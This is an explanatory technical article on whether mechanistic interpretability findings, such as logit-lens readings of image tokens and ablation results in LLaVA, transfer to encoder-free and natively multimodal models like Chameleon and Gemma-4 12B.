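# Whether mechanistic findings transfer across adapter-based and natively multimodal models

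## Kinds of multimodal model and what it means for a finding to transfer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, and sometimes images. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all accept images, as do many models with publicly available weights. Nearly all vision-language models are built on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer represents each token in a sequence as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets each position draw information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each position separately. In text, a token is a word or part of one. Images have no equally natural unit, so developers represent them in several ways.

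Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts. For a vision-language model, a researcher might ask at which positions the model holds the information that a photograph shows a zebra, and which layers move that information to the place where the answer forms. Much of this research uses LLaVA or close relatives of it. LLaVA is an open model that joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small trained connector, the projector. Such models are called adapter-based. Researchers use them more because they are cheap to build and easy to take apart than because they are typical. Several recent models have no image encoder, or were trained on images and text together from the start. For most findings from LLaVA, it is an open question whether they hold in these models. The answer matters in practice because anyone who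 corrects a model's behaviour by editing its internal activations would like the method to keep working when the design changes.

### One photograph through LLaVA-1.5

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a zebra and asks, "What animal is this?" The model first scales the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, the input size listed in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), a paper that builds on the 7B-parameter version. It then cuts the photograph into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels.

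These patches go to the image encoder, a 24-layer transformer called CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions, so its output is already weighted towards the things a caption would mention. Inside CLIP, each patch can exchange information with every other patch. CLIP then outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch.

The language model expects longer vectors, and the projector supplies them. In the original LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out, the projector was a single trainable matrix:

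$$H = W \cdot Z, \qquad Z = g(X)$$

Here *X* is the image, *g* the encoder, *Z* the encoder's output and *H* the resulting sequence of image tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper behind LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP. For a larger version of the model, *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives an input table of 576 × 1,024 and an output table of 576 × 5,120. The output width in the 7B version is 4,096. Training first uses image captions to teach the model to line up the two representations, then uses questions and instructions about images.

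The 576 image tokens now come before the question tokens in the input to Vicuna-7B, a language model with 32 layers. Attention in Vicuna is causal, so each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The image tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. The model has to pick out the information relevant to the question at the text positions, which can read from the image tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its output vocabulary matrix, and "zebra" should get the highest score.

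### The same photograph in three other designs

Llama 3.2 Vision, from Meta, also starts with a separate image encoder and an existing language model. Meta added cross-attention layers at intervals in the language model, and in these layers the text positions attend directly to the encoder's output, so the encoder's vectors never join the text sequence. The zebra has no image tokens inside the language model, only a marker that stands for the whole picture. A finding about what happens at LLaVA's image tokens therefore can't be applied to this model without being adapted.

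Chameleon, another Meta model, processes pictures as sequences of tokens, as it does text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024), which studies Chameleon and five other models, describes how a network called a VQ-GAN turns each picture into discrete codes. The VQ-GAN learns to compress an image into entries from a fixed codebook and to rebuild the image from them. Each code gets its input vector from a lookup table, as a word does, and a special end-of-image token marks where text resumes. Meta trained the transformer from scratch to predict the next token in sequences of words and image codes, so Chameleon can generate pictures as well as read them. The VQ-GAN is also an encoder, but it learned to rebuild pixels, and little in that training pushes two different photographs of zebras towards the same codes.

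Gemma-4 12B has no encoder of either sort. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it cuts the picture into patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each represented by 6,912 numbers (three colour values per pixel). A single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters turns these numbers into an input vector, whereas the bigger Gemma 4 models use an encoder with 550 million parameters. The model also adds an embedding that marks the patch's position in the picture. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which adapts the pipeline for its own experiments, also lists several normalisations and a second linear projection. None of these steps lets patches exchange information, so the language model has to make any comparison between distant parts of the zebra. The patches are also much larger than LLaVA-1.5's, and at that model's resolution they would yield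 49 image tokens instead of 576.

Two smaller facts about Gemma-4 12B affect how one can study it. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) points out that five of every six layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited stretch of the sequence, so in a long input most layers give a text token no direct access to a distant image. The paper also reports that the model's usual layout puts text before images. The image tokens can therefore attend to that text, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 they cannot attend to a question that follows them.

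### Five choices behind the labels

The usual distinction between adapter-based models such as LLaVA and native ones such as Chameleon combines at least five design choices that developers can make separately.

One difference between multimodal models is whether they have a separate image encoder with its own earlier training, though some cases fall in between. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares pretrained encoders that stay frozen, pretrained encoders that keep learning, encoders trained from scratch with the rest of the model, and models with only a patch embedding. It also considers vision-only modules placed inside the shared transformer. The comparisons keep the transformer, data, compute and number of image tokens (256 per image) the same, except when one of these is the variable being tested.

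Image tokens can be continuous vectors, as in LLaVA, or discrete codes, as in Chameleon. This choice does not determine what the tokens contain. VILA-U, another model in *The Narrow Gate*, starts from CLIP-based features and rounds them to discrete codes that are still close to language.

The transformer itself may start as a pretrained language model or from random weights. A model without an encoder can also start from a pretrained language model. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues fed image patches straight into a transformer that began as a 1B-parameter language model, and compared it with the same kind of model trained on images and text from the first step.

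Multimodal models also differ in whether they produce only text or images as well, and this difference affects training. Serra and colleagues note that Chameleon, Emu3, Janus and VILA-U learn by predicting both image and text tokens, while LLaVA and Pixtral learn only by predicting text. The vectors at image positions in LLaVA are therefore trained only to help predict later text, whereas those in Chameleon must also help predict the next image token and may well look different.

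Models also differ in where image information enters the language model. LLaVA inserts it once, at the input, while Llama 3.2 Vision supplies it through cross-attention at several depths. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* modifies LLaVA so that features from every fourth layer of CLIP reach the language model.

The table classifies ten models by these five choices. The entries for Pixtral, Janus, VILA-U, Chameleon and Emu3 follow Serra and colleagues. The LLaVA model they used is LLaVA-OneVision, which is built on the language model Qwen2-7B and is later than the version in the table. BAGEL is a ByteDance model that both understands and generates images.

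| Model | Image front end | Image tokens | Language model | Output | Where the image enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pretrained encoder (CLIP) | Continuous | Pretrained (Vicuna-7B) | Text | Input sequence |
| Pixtral-12B | Separate encoder | Continuous | Pretrained (Mistral Nemo 12B) | Text | Input sequence |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Separate encoder | None in the sequence | Pretrained (Llama 3.1) | Text | Cross-attention at several depths |
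| Janus-1.3B | Pretrained encoder (SigLIP) for understanding, separate path for generation | Continuous for understanding, discrete for generation | Pretrained (DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B) | Text and images | Input sequence |
| VILA-U | CLIP-based features, then a codebook | Discrete | Pretrained (LLaMA-2-7B) | Text and images | Input sequence |
| BAGEL | Pretrained encoder for understanding, image autoencoder for generation | Continuous | Pretrained (Qwen2.5) | Text and images | Input sequence |
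| Chameleon | VQ-GAN tokenizer | Discrete | From scratch | Text and images | Input sequence |
| Emu3 | VQ-GAN tokenizer | Discrete | From scratch | Text and images | Input sequence |
| Gemma-4 12B | None (linear projection of 48 × 48 patches) | Continuous | From scratch | Text | Input sequence |
| Inkling-Small | None (four-layer MLP on 40 × 40 patches) | Continuous | From scratch, by inference from the larger Inkling | Text | Input sequence |

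Harwath and colleagues describe Inkling-Small, a Thinking Machines Lab model, as having 42 layers, with 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters active at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) states that the larger Inkling was trained from scratch, but says only that the small model had a similar recipe. Whether Inkling-Small has an encoder depends partly on what counts as one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) refers to a "hierarchical patch encoder". Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes a simple stack of linear layers that merges the pixels of a patch step by step, and contrasts it with models that have separate encoders. It is reasonable to count Inkling-Small as encoder-free because, unlike CLIP, this module works within each patch and does not compare patches across the picture.

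Every model in the table that relies on a separate encoder also starts from a pretrained language model, and every model without one starts from scratch. (Chameleon and Emu3 have image tokenizers, but no encoder linked to text.) If the two groups behave differently inside, we cannot tell from these ten models whether the encoder or the training history is responsible. The effects of other choices are easier to separate. Janus and BAGEL generate images and still have a pretrained encoder and language model, so a property that they share with LLaVA but not with Chameleon cannot come from image output alone. VILA-U allows the same comparison for discrete tokens. But the models also differ in size and training data, so we can attribute a difference to architecture only with an experiment that changes one choice and keeps the rest fixed. Such experiments are rare outside the scaling studies.

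### What "native" means, and to whom

The word "native" hides the same problem, because authors use it for different combinations of these choices.

Serra and colleagues use "native" most strictly. Their native models train from scratch on images and text, have neither a pretrained language model nor a CLIP-type encoder, and generate both images and text. Chameleon and Emu3 meet this definition, but Gemma-4 12B would not because it produces only text.

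Shukor and colleagues count a model as native if it learns all modalities together from scratch, without pretrained parts. This includes late-fusion models, in which a separate image encoder processes the picture before the language model gets it, provided the encoder also learns from scratch. Their own models output text. Gemma-4 12B clearly fits this definition. Chameleon is a doubtful case because it depends on an image tokenizer. They also would not call it early-fusion, since they reserve that label for models that take continuous patches. Other authors call a model early-fusion whenever image patches or image codes share the transformer with text from its first layer, and that broader sense is more useful for comparing mechanisms.

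Developers use the term "natively multimodal" even more loosely. Google DeepMind applies it to the entire Gemma 4 family, although every size except the 12B has a vision encoder whose weights stay frozen during pre-training. In the model card for Inkling-Small, the term means that all modalities enter a shared space and one decoder processes them jointly. That definition would also cover LLaVA-1.5, which is probably not intended.

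The more careful definitions of "native" all require training on images and text together from the start. It is safest to use the word in that sense and to state any further condition. Because definitions vary, two papers can report conflicting results about "native models" without disagreeing.

### Tools for looking inside

All the tools in this field work on a model's intermediate vectors. The running vector at a given position is known as the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector; it computes something and adds it. Writing $x_i^l$ for the vector at position *i* after layer *l*:

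$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \text{(what the attention and MLP of layer } l \text{ add)}$$

Information about the zebra can thus sit at one position for many layers until some later layer makes use of it.

A model's output vocabulary matrix turns its final vector into a score for every word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, or to an image token, and lists the highest-scoring words. If "zebra" or "stripes" comes up at a patch on a zebra's flank, the vector there has a component that the output matrix would translate into those words. If no relevant word comes up, the information may still be present, because a middle layer may store it in a direction that the output matrix does not pick up.

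Sparse autoencoders go further and try to break a vector into parts. An activation in a transformer usually mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e}x + b_{e}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{d}f + b_{d}$$

Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises the number or size of the non-zero entries in *f*. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature, which people can sometimes interpret (as stripes or printed text, for example). The dictionary is specific to one model and one layer, so feature 4,012 in an autoencoder for LLaVA has no particular relation to feature 4,012 in one for Gemma.

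To compare whole sets of representations, researchers often use centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Take the same inputs, record one vector per input in each of two places, and stack the vectors as the rows of two matrices *X* and *Y*, with the mean of every column subtracted. Then, in the linear version,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

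where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the two places arrange the inputs in a similar pattern, and it ignores rotation and uniform scaling. The vectors may also have different lengths. Harwath and colleagues, for instance, use CKA to check how much the representation of an image changes when the accompanying text changes.

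Serra and colleagues use a related measure, neighbourhood overlap, to estimate how much information a position carries about the content of an image. For each image, they find the 30 nearest neighbours of its vector at that position and count how many belong to the same class. If the vectors for zebra photographs lie mostly near those for other zebra photographs, the position encodes the animal. The measure is a useful check on attention weights, which can be misleading. Some positions in Chameleon receive a lot of attention but carry almost no information about the image's class.

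### Tools for changing what is there

Everything so far is observation. To learn what a part of the model does, one has to change it and see what follows.

Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights, which measure how strongly one position draws information from another, to zero. For example, an experimenter might zero all the weights that let question positions draw on image positions in layers 10 to 15. If the model can no longer answer correctly, it needed information that moved from the image to the question in those layers. If the answer doesn't change, the information may have moved in earlier or later layers, or through a third position that the experimenter left alone.

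Activation patching moves content from one run to another. One runs the model on a picture of a zebra and records the vector at some position and layer. One then runs it on a picture of a horse, and at that point swaps in the recorded vector. Should the model now answer "zebra", the vector carried the identity of the animal, and the later layers used it. Serra and colleagues score such experiments by comparing two probability distributions over the next word, *q* from the patched run and *p* from the run on the target image:

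$$\text{Similarity}(q,p) = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

If the patched run gives "zebra" 0.7 and "horse" 0.3, and the zebra picture itself gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the patch reproduced the target's distribution exactly.

Steering adds or removes a direction in a model's activations. A common recipe takes the average activation over examples with some property and subtracts the average over examples without it to get a direction *v*. During a later run, one replaces *x* with *x* + α*v* to promote the property, where α sets the strength, or removes the component of *x* along *v* to suppress it. Steering needs no retraining, but it is closely tied to one model's coordinates. A direction from a model of width 4,096 cannot be added to the vectors of Gemma-4 12B, whose width is 3,840. Equal widths would not help much, because two models can arrange their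 concepts in the same pattern but rotated relative to each other. The borrowed direction would then correspond to the wrong concept even though CKA would be high, so high similarity between two models does not justify copying an edit from one to the other.

### What it means for a finding to transfer

If a paper reports that certain attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) bring object information to the text in LLaVA, what would count as the same finding in Chameleon? Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, raises this question for language models. He notes that all such research examines particular model instances, each with its own architecture, initial weights and training dataset, while its conclusions are usually about models in general. The available models are not a representative sample,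 because research and commercial interests determined which ones exist. This problem applies with some force to the multimodal literature, which centres on LLaVA.

There is also the difficulty of saying what "the same" means. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so even two training runs of one architecture on one dataset need not put a function in the same head. Trott proposes five axes along which a claim might carry over:

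- functional: the components do the same job, wherever they are
- positional: they lie in the same layer, or at the same relative depth
- developmental: they appear at the same point in training
- relational: they connect to other components in the same way
- configurational: they correspond to the same region or geometric arrangement in the space of weights or activations

Induction heads are his example of a finding that transfers well on several axes. These heads detect that the current token occurred earlier in the text and predict the token that followed it. Researchers have found them in language models of many sizes. They form at similar stages of training, always work with a second type of head that attends to the previous token, and tend to occur at similar relative depths.

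In his own test, Trott studied something even simpler, heads that attend from each token to the one before it. He used Pythia, a suite of small language models released with several training runs that differ only in their random seed. He tested nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 16 checkpoints from each run. He ran sentences from ten English stories through every checkpoint and calculated, for each head, the average share of attention that went to the preceding token.

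The heads formed at very similar times across models and seeds. Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens), and a single curve fitted to all models and seeds explained 95% of the variance. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more sharply. The layer in which the heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others, and across sizes there was little agreement beyond a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

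Trott acknowledges that this is a modest experiment. He identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so he did not examine the functional axis, which he regards as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Still, the Pythia models share their data and basic architecture, and the mechanism is very simple. If its location varies even among these models, we should not expect a layer number from LLaVA to hold in Gemma-4 12B without separate evidence.

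There would still be reasons to study transfer even if automated methods could find the relevant circuit in any new model within hours, with no need to predict it from an older model. Trott argues that one would still want to know which differences between models produce which differences between mechanisms. On a practical level, such methods require access to the weights, which the developers of the most widely used models do not provide.

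Trott's list needs some adjustment for multimodal models. The developmental axis is hard to use because few developers of vision-language models release intermediate training checkpoints. Relations between components can usually go into the description of what the mechanism does. None of the five axes directly covers the result of an edit, which matters most to anyone who wants to intervene on a model. Four levels cover most of what researchers claim: the function, its location, the exact component that performs it, and the effect of intervening on it.

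The claim that LLaVA's text tokens learn what a picture shows by attending to the image tokens transfers to Chameleon at the level of function. Chameleon must also have some attention pathway that carries the picture's content to the text, or it could not answer questions about images. The claim fails at the level of location, because Serra and colleagues found that most of the content in Chameleon passes through the single end-of-image token rather than through the many image tokens, as it does in LLaVA. A claim about the component would name a particular head in a particular layer of LLaVA, and Trott's result gives reason to doubt that the same head would appear even in a second training run of LLaVA. The effect of an intervention differs too. Cutting the text off from all of the image tokens damages Chameleon's captions less than cutting it off from the end-of-image token, so a method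 that blocks image tokens because this works in LLaVA would miss the main route.

Location needs more care in these models than in Trott's, because there is no neutral way to count depth. By layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5's language model, a picture has already passed through CLIP's 24 layers. By layer 12 of Gemma-4 12B, it has passed through only a linear projection and the model's first 11 layers, though Harwath and colleagues argue that the early layers do much of what an encoder does. The claim that "object identity forms a third of the way up" could therefore be true of both models or only one, depending on whether the count starts at the pixels or at the language model's first layer.

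The four levels are also not strictly ordered. A component may have a clear counterpart in a second model, yet removing that counterpart may change nothing because another component does the same job. Conversely, an intervention may work in two models even though its target lies in different places, as long as the target is described by its function. The instruction "block image tokens 1 to 576" makes sense only for LLaVA-1.5 and models with the same layout. "Find the positions from which the text gets its information about the image, and block those" can be carried out in both LLaVA and Chameleon, but it requires a new search in each model.

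## Reading image tokens as words

In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens that cover an object hold most of the information the model needs to name it. In the later layers, the logit lens decodes some of those tokens as words for the object. Both findings come from adapter-based models, and the second depends heavily on the choice of tool. If the logit lens finds no words in another kind of model, that model may represent images differently, or the tool may not suit that model.

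### Where LLaVA keeps an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, located object information by ablation, which means removing part of a model's internal content and checking what the model can no longer do. They chose photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, in which a single target object covered roughly 2–4% of the picture. Since a model can often infer an object from its surroundings, they made a copy of each photograph with the object hidden behind noise. They kept a photograph only if the model named the object in the original and failed to name it in the copy, which left 4,318 images.

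They then replaced selected image tokens, just before the language model's first layer, with the average image token from 50,000 other pictures. The average token is roughly the size of a normal image token, so any damage should come from the missing content and not from an unusual input. They tested the model in three ways: asking it to describe the image, asking whether the object was present, and asking 100 handmade questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications that became wrong.

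| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object tokens and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually large norms | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The gradient scores estimate how much each token contributes to the answer "Yes", so they are a much stronger baseline than random choice. Removing the tokens with large norms tested the rival idea that the model relies on a few background tokens in which the image encoder stores a summary of the whole picture. This removal had almost no effect. In a second model, LLaVA-Phi, replacing the object tokens and their neighbours caused drops of 83%, 86% and 96% on the three tests, again far more than replacing 40 high-gradient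 tokens did.

The paper's headline drop of over 70% came from ablating the ring of neighbouring tokens along with the object's own. When only the object's tokens were ablated, the model still described the object in two thirds of cases. This is expected with CLIP, in which patches exchange information before they reach the language model. Because the ablation takes place at the language model's input, it mainly measures how the encoder and projector distribute information, which limits what it can show about other designs. In Gemma-4 12B, each image token at that point contains only its own pixels, so removing the tokens over a zebra would remove the zebra by construction. A useful version of the test for such a model would have to replace tokens at later layers.

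Neo and colleagues also checked whether the answer draws directly on these tokens. On the 100 open questions, they used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to the object tokens and their neighbours. About 18% of the correct answers became wrong when they did this in layers 15 to 24, and 33% when they did it in all layers. Replacing the same tokens at the input had made 87% wrong. Much of the object information therefore probably reaches the answer through intermediate positions, such as the words of the question.

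### When the words appear

The logit lens test used 170 photographs with larger objects. The score for each photograph was the percentage of the object's tokens whose top word was the correct class name, at the layer where the lens worked best. The average score was 23.7%, and the best layer was on average layer 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer. Choosing the best layer for each image raises the score, but the score also excludes more specific readings. On a patterned sweater, for example, the lens gave the fragments "swe" and "diam", presumably from "sweater" and "diamond".

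It is somewhat surprising that this works, since LLaVA's training sets no prediction target at image positions. In Qwen2-VL-2B, another adapter-based model, the timing was also late, with the best layer averaging 25.1 of 29, but the share of correct tokens fell to 6.5%. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives an example of the same timing, in which image tokens covering a plate yield nothing useful in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

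A natural reading is that image tokens enter the language model in a form unlike text, and its layers gradually translate them into language. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this translation without relying on the output vocabulary. They pointed out that the logit lens makes sense only where a layer's vectors resemble the model's output, which happens in late layers, so it can't tell us much about the early layers, where the language model first processes the image.

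Their model joined CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with 26 layers. They froze both and trained only a linear projector, using the LLaVA-1.5 training data. Since the language model could not adapt to images, the projector had to produce something that the model could already process. This also let them use Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the text activations of Gemma 2. (In LLaVA-1.5, training also changes the language model, so it is less obvious that autoencoders from the original model would still fit.)

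The first measure was how badly each layer's autoencoder reconstructed the image tokens:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert v_i^l - \mathrm{SAE}_l(v_i^l)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $v_i^l$ is the vector of image token *i* at layer *l*, and *N* is the number of image tokens. A large error means the token does not look like a combination of the features that text produces at that layer. The second measure was the fraction of the dictionary that became active, since familiar inputs should need only a few features. For the third, they discarded features that fired on too many inputs, took the three strongest that remained, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. As a baseline, they ran text that stated the same information.

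The first two measures used 5,000 examples and the third 1,000. All three converged at around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that image tokens are fundamentally misaligned with the language model's early layers, and that the model's features come to represent them only in the middle to late layers. Their model scored 39.6% on GQA, a test of questions about images, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, so the exact layer may differ in better-trained models.

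Another limitation is that each autoencoder is trained on text activations from only one layer. If an image token at layer 4 resembled text at layer 12, the layer 4 autoencoder would reconstruct it poorly, even though the language model produces similar activations when it processes text.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, found something very close to this. They start from the observation that most lenses do the same thing. A lens takes an image token's vector *h*, compares it with a set of reference vectors $r_j$ that have known meanings, and returns the descriptions with the highest scores:

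$$s_j = f(h, r_j)$$

The logit lens uses the output vocabulary as its reference set. Another method, which Krojer and colleagues call EmbeddingLens, uses the input vectors of the vocabulary. In both cases each reference stands for an isolated word or part of a word, and the references stay the same whichever layer *h* comes from. LatentLens replaces them with vectors that the language model produces for words inside phrases. It works as follows:

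1. Run about 3 million short phrases describing parts of images through the language model, without any pictures. Store the vectors for their tokens at eight layers, from layer 1 to near the top, with at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer.
2. Give the vision-language model a picture and record an image token at some layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and all stored vectors, including those from other layers.
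4. Return the five closest matches with the phrases they came from. A patch on a clock tower might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

To score the lenses, GPT-5 looked at the picture with the patch marked and judged whether any of the five words related to it. The authors checked 1,020 of these judgements and agreed with 84% of them. They applied all three lenses to the same layers of the same 15 models and averaged the scores across models.

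| Lens | Reference vectors | Interpretable image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input vocabulary | 32% |
| Logit lens | Output vocabulary | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from eight layers | 68% |

The logit lens and LatentLens differ most in the early layers. In nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of tokens interpretable in the lower layers. LatentLens made 60% to 85% interpretable from the input onward in nearly all of these models. The language-like content was therefore present from the start, so the late rise under the logit lens cannot be when it first appears. The rise more likely shows the vectors moving towards the output vocabulary.

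Image tokens at the language model's input best matched text representations from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It could reconcile their result with that of Venhoff and colleagues, because an autoencoder restricted to early-layer text would miss a resemblance to middle-layer text. Nobody has tested this explanation on Venhoff and colleagues' model. The leap plausibly occurs because the image encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so its output is more like a word the model has processed in context than a word's initial embedding. Image tokens in the nine models also changed little as they passed through the layers. Their cosine similarity with their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

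The logit lens can also return the wrong word for printed text. On an image token covering the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato". "Potato" is a reasonable guess at the next word, but it does not describe what the patch contains.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They extracted a vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" from text in Gemma 3, then optimised the pixels of an image until its internal representation aligned with that vector. Even at layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognisable features for concepts such as animals, activities and seasons. The agreement is more convincing because this method needs neither a vocabulary lens nor a list of nearest neighbours.

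The 68% warrants some caution because the judge accepted abstract associations and words for things elsewhere in the picture, and only one word out of five had to be suitable. About 12% of tokens passed even in a model whose projector had barely begun training, which gives a rough baseline. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged only 33–35%, although the paper's abstract claims that most image tokens are interpretable in all the models.

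The training task mattered more than the projector's form. Replacing the three-layer MLP with a single matrix changed the share of interpretable tokens by 0.2 percentage points. Training the projector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture cut the share by 34 points, and most of the remaining words were generic, such as "upper" and "background". Joining an encoder to a language model is therefore not enough to make image tokens word-like. Changing the random seed barely affected the overall share, but only half of the five nearest neighbours stayed the same, so even between two runs of the same design, interpretability transfers better than the particular words.

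### How far the fifteen models reach

All 15 models are adapter-based, with a separate image encoder and a connector. The nine controlled models combine three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B) with three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). The other six are Molmo-7B-D, Molmo-72B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Krojer and colleagues leave natively multimodal models to future work.

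In the controlled set, DINOv2's tokens were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, although DINOv2 learned from images alone. Interpretable tokens therefore do not require an encoder trained with language. But all 15 models have a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model, so we cannot tell from this study whether either is necessary.

There is good reason to expect a different result at the input of an encoder-free model. The proposed explanation for the Mid-Layer Leap is that an encoder has already put each patch into context. Gemma-4 12B has no encoder to do this before layer 1, and a patch from the middle of a zebra's flank may contain only a few stripes. If LatentLens found no "zebra" there, the likely reason would be that the model had not yet identified the animal. Words could still appear at later layers, so it makes more sense to compare the models across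 all layers than at layer 1 alone.

### What happened with Chameleon

Researchers have tried a lens on discrete image codes mainly in Chameleon. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Chameleon-7B, although *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) still listed using it on models with discrete image codes as possible future work. Published lens readings of Emu3 or encoder-free models are rare at best.

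Wu and colleagues ran the same two tests on Chameleon and LLaVA. The first compared the total logit-lens probability of the nouns in a picture's caption, averaged over the picture's image tokens, with the total for an unrelated caption. The matching caption scored higher in both models. The second test took each patch mostly covered by one labelled object and compared the probability of the correct label with that of a random label. In LLaVA, the correct label was clearly more probable. In Chameleon, it was more probable in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

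This could be a real difference between the models. Chameleon's image codes come from a network trained to reconstruct pixels, so the transformer has to compute object identity itself. It may collect the result somewhere other than the patch. The end-of-image token is an obvious candidate because much of the picture's content passes through it.

The logit lens is also badly suited to Chameleon because, unlike LLaVA, Chameleon learns to predict the next image code at most image positions. Its later layers should therefore turn the vector towards vocabulary entries for image codes, which have no English names. A token could carry "zebra" in its middle layers and still give nearly all its probability to image codes.

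A further problem affects any lens based on word vectors. Serra and colleagues found that image and text tokens in Chameleon and Emu3 occupy almost separate regions of activation space. Suppose that an image token's vector is $h = m + c$, where *m* is a large component common to all image tokens and *c* is the content of this one. The logit lens then gives a word with output vector *w* the score

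$$w \cdot h = w \cdot m + w \cdot c$$

The first term is the same for every picture. If it varies more from word to word than the second term does, the same few irrelevant words will rank highest for every picture, however much *c* resembles "zebra". Cosine similarity has the same problem, and the large common component also pushes all the similarities towards zero. LatentLens would avoid the problem of image codes but not this one. Its matches are already loose in adapter-based models. At layer 16, the similarities with the nearest text vector in some models cluster around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4, or angles of roughly 80 and 68 degrees.

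Removing a shared component can help the logit lens decode image tokens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes late-layer image tokens in vision-language models that the lens decodes as commas, articles and prepositions. Once a component associated with text in general is removed, the same tokens decode as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The content was already present, but the lens did not show it, even though the lens should work best in late layers.

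### Telling a failed tool from an absent mechanism

If a lens finds no readable words at image positions, the information may still be there in another form, so one should check before concluding that the model lacks a mechanism. A trained classifier or a nearest-neighbour test can do this without assuming that the model stores images as words. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined the value vectors at image positions, which attention copies to other positions. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, these vectors separated objects from their backgrounds best at layers 14 and 15, after which performance fell steeply. In LLaVA-1.5, class names were easiest to read at much later layers. The models and the vectors differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that visual detail and readable words peak at different depths.

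If such a test recovers the object and the lens does not, the content is present but in a form the lens cannot decode. If neither finds it at the patches, other positions and layers should be checked before concluding that it is absent. Running the lens on the same model's text tokens, and on a model where it is known to work, also helps. Without those controls, a blank result may show only that the software or the reference set is wrong.

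Content that is readable through a lens may still play no part in the answer. In a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words, possibly a count of the fruit, at background tokens. Removing those tokens did not change the description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens.

Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon images containing two plain colours. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the vectors at the patches of one colour with the output-vocabulary vector for a new colour word minus that for the old one. They then asked the model which two colours were in the image. An answer counted as a success only if it named both the new colour and the one left unchanged, which guards against the possibility that the inserted word simply makes the model repeat that word. At the best layer, the intervention succeeded in more than 80% of 48 cases.

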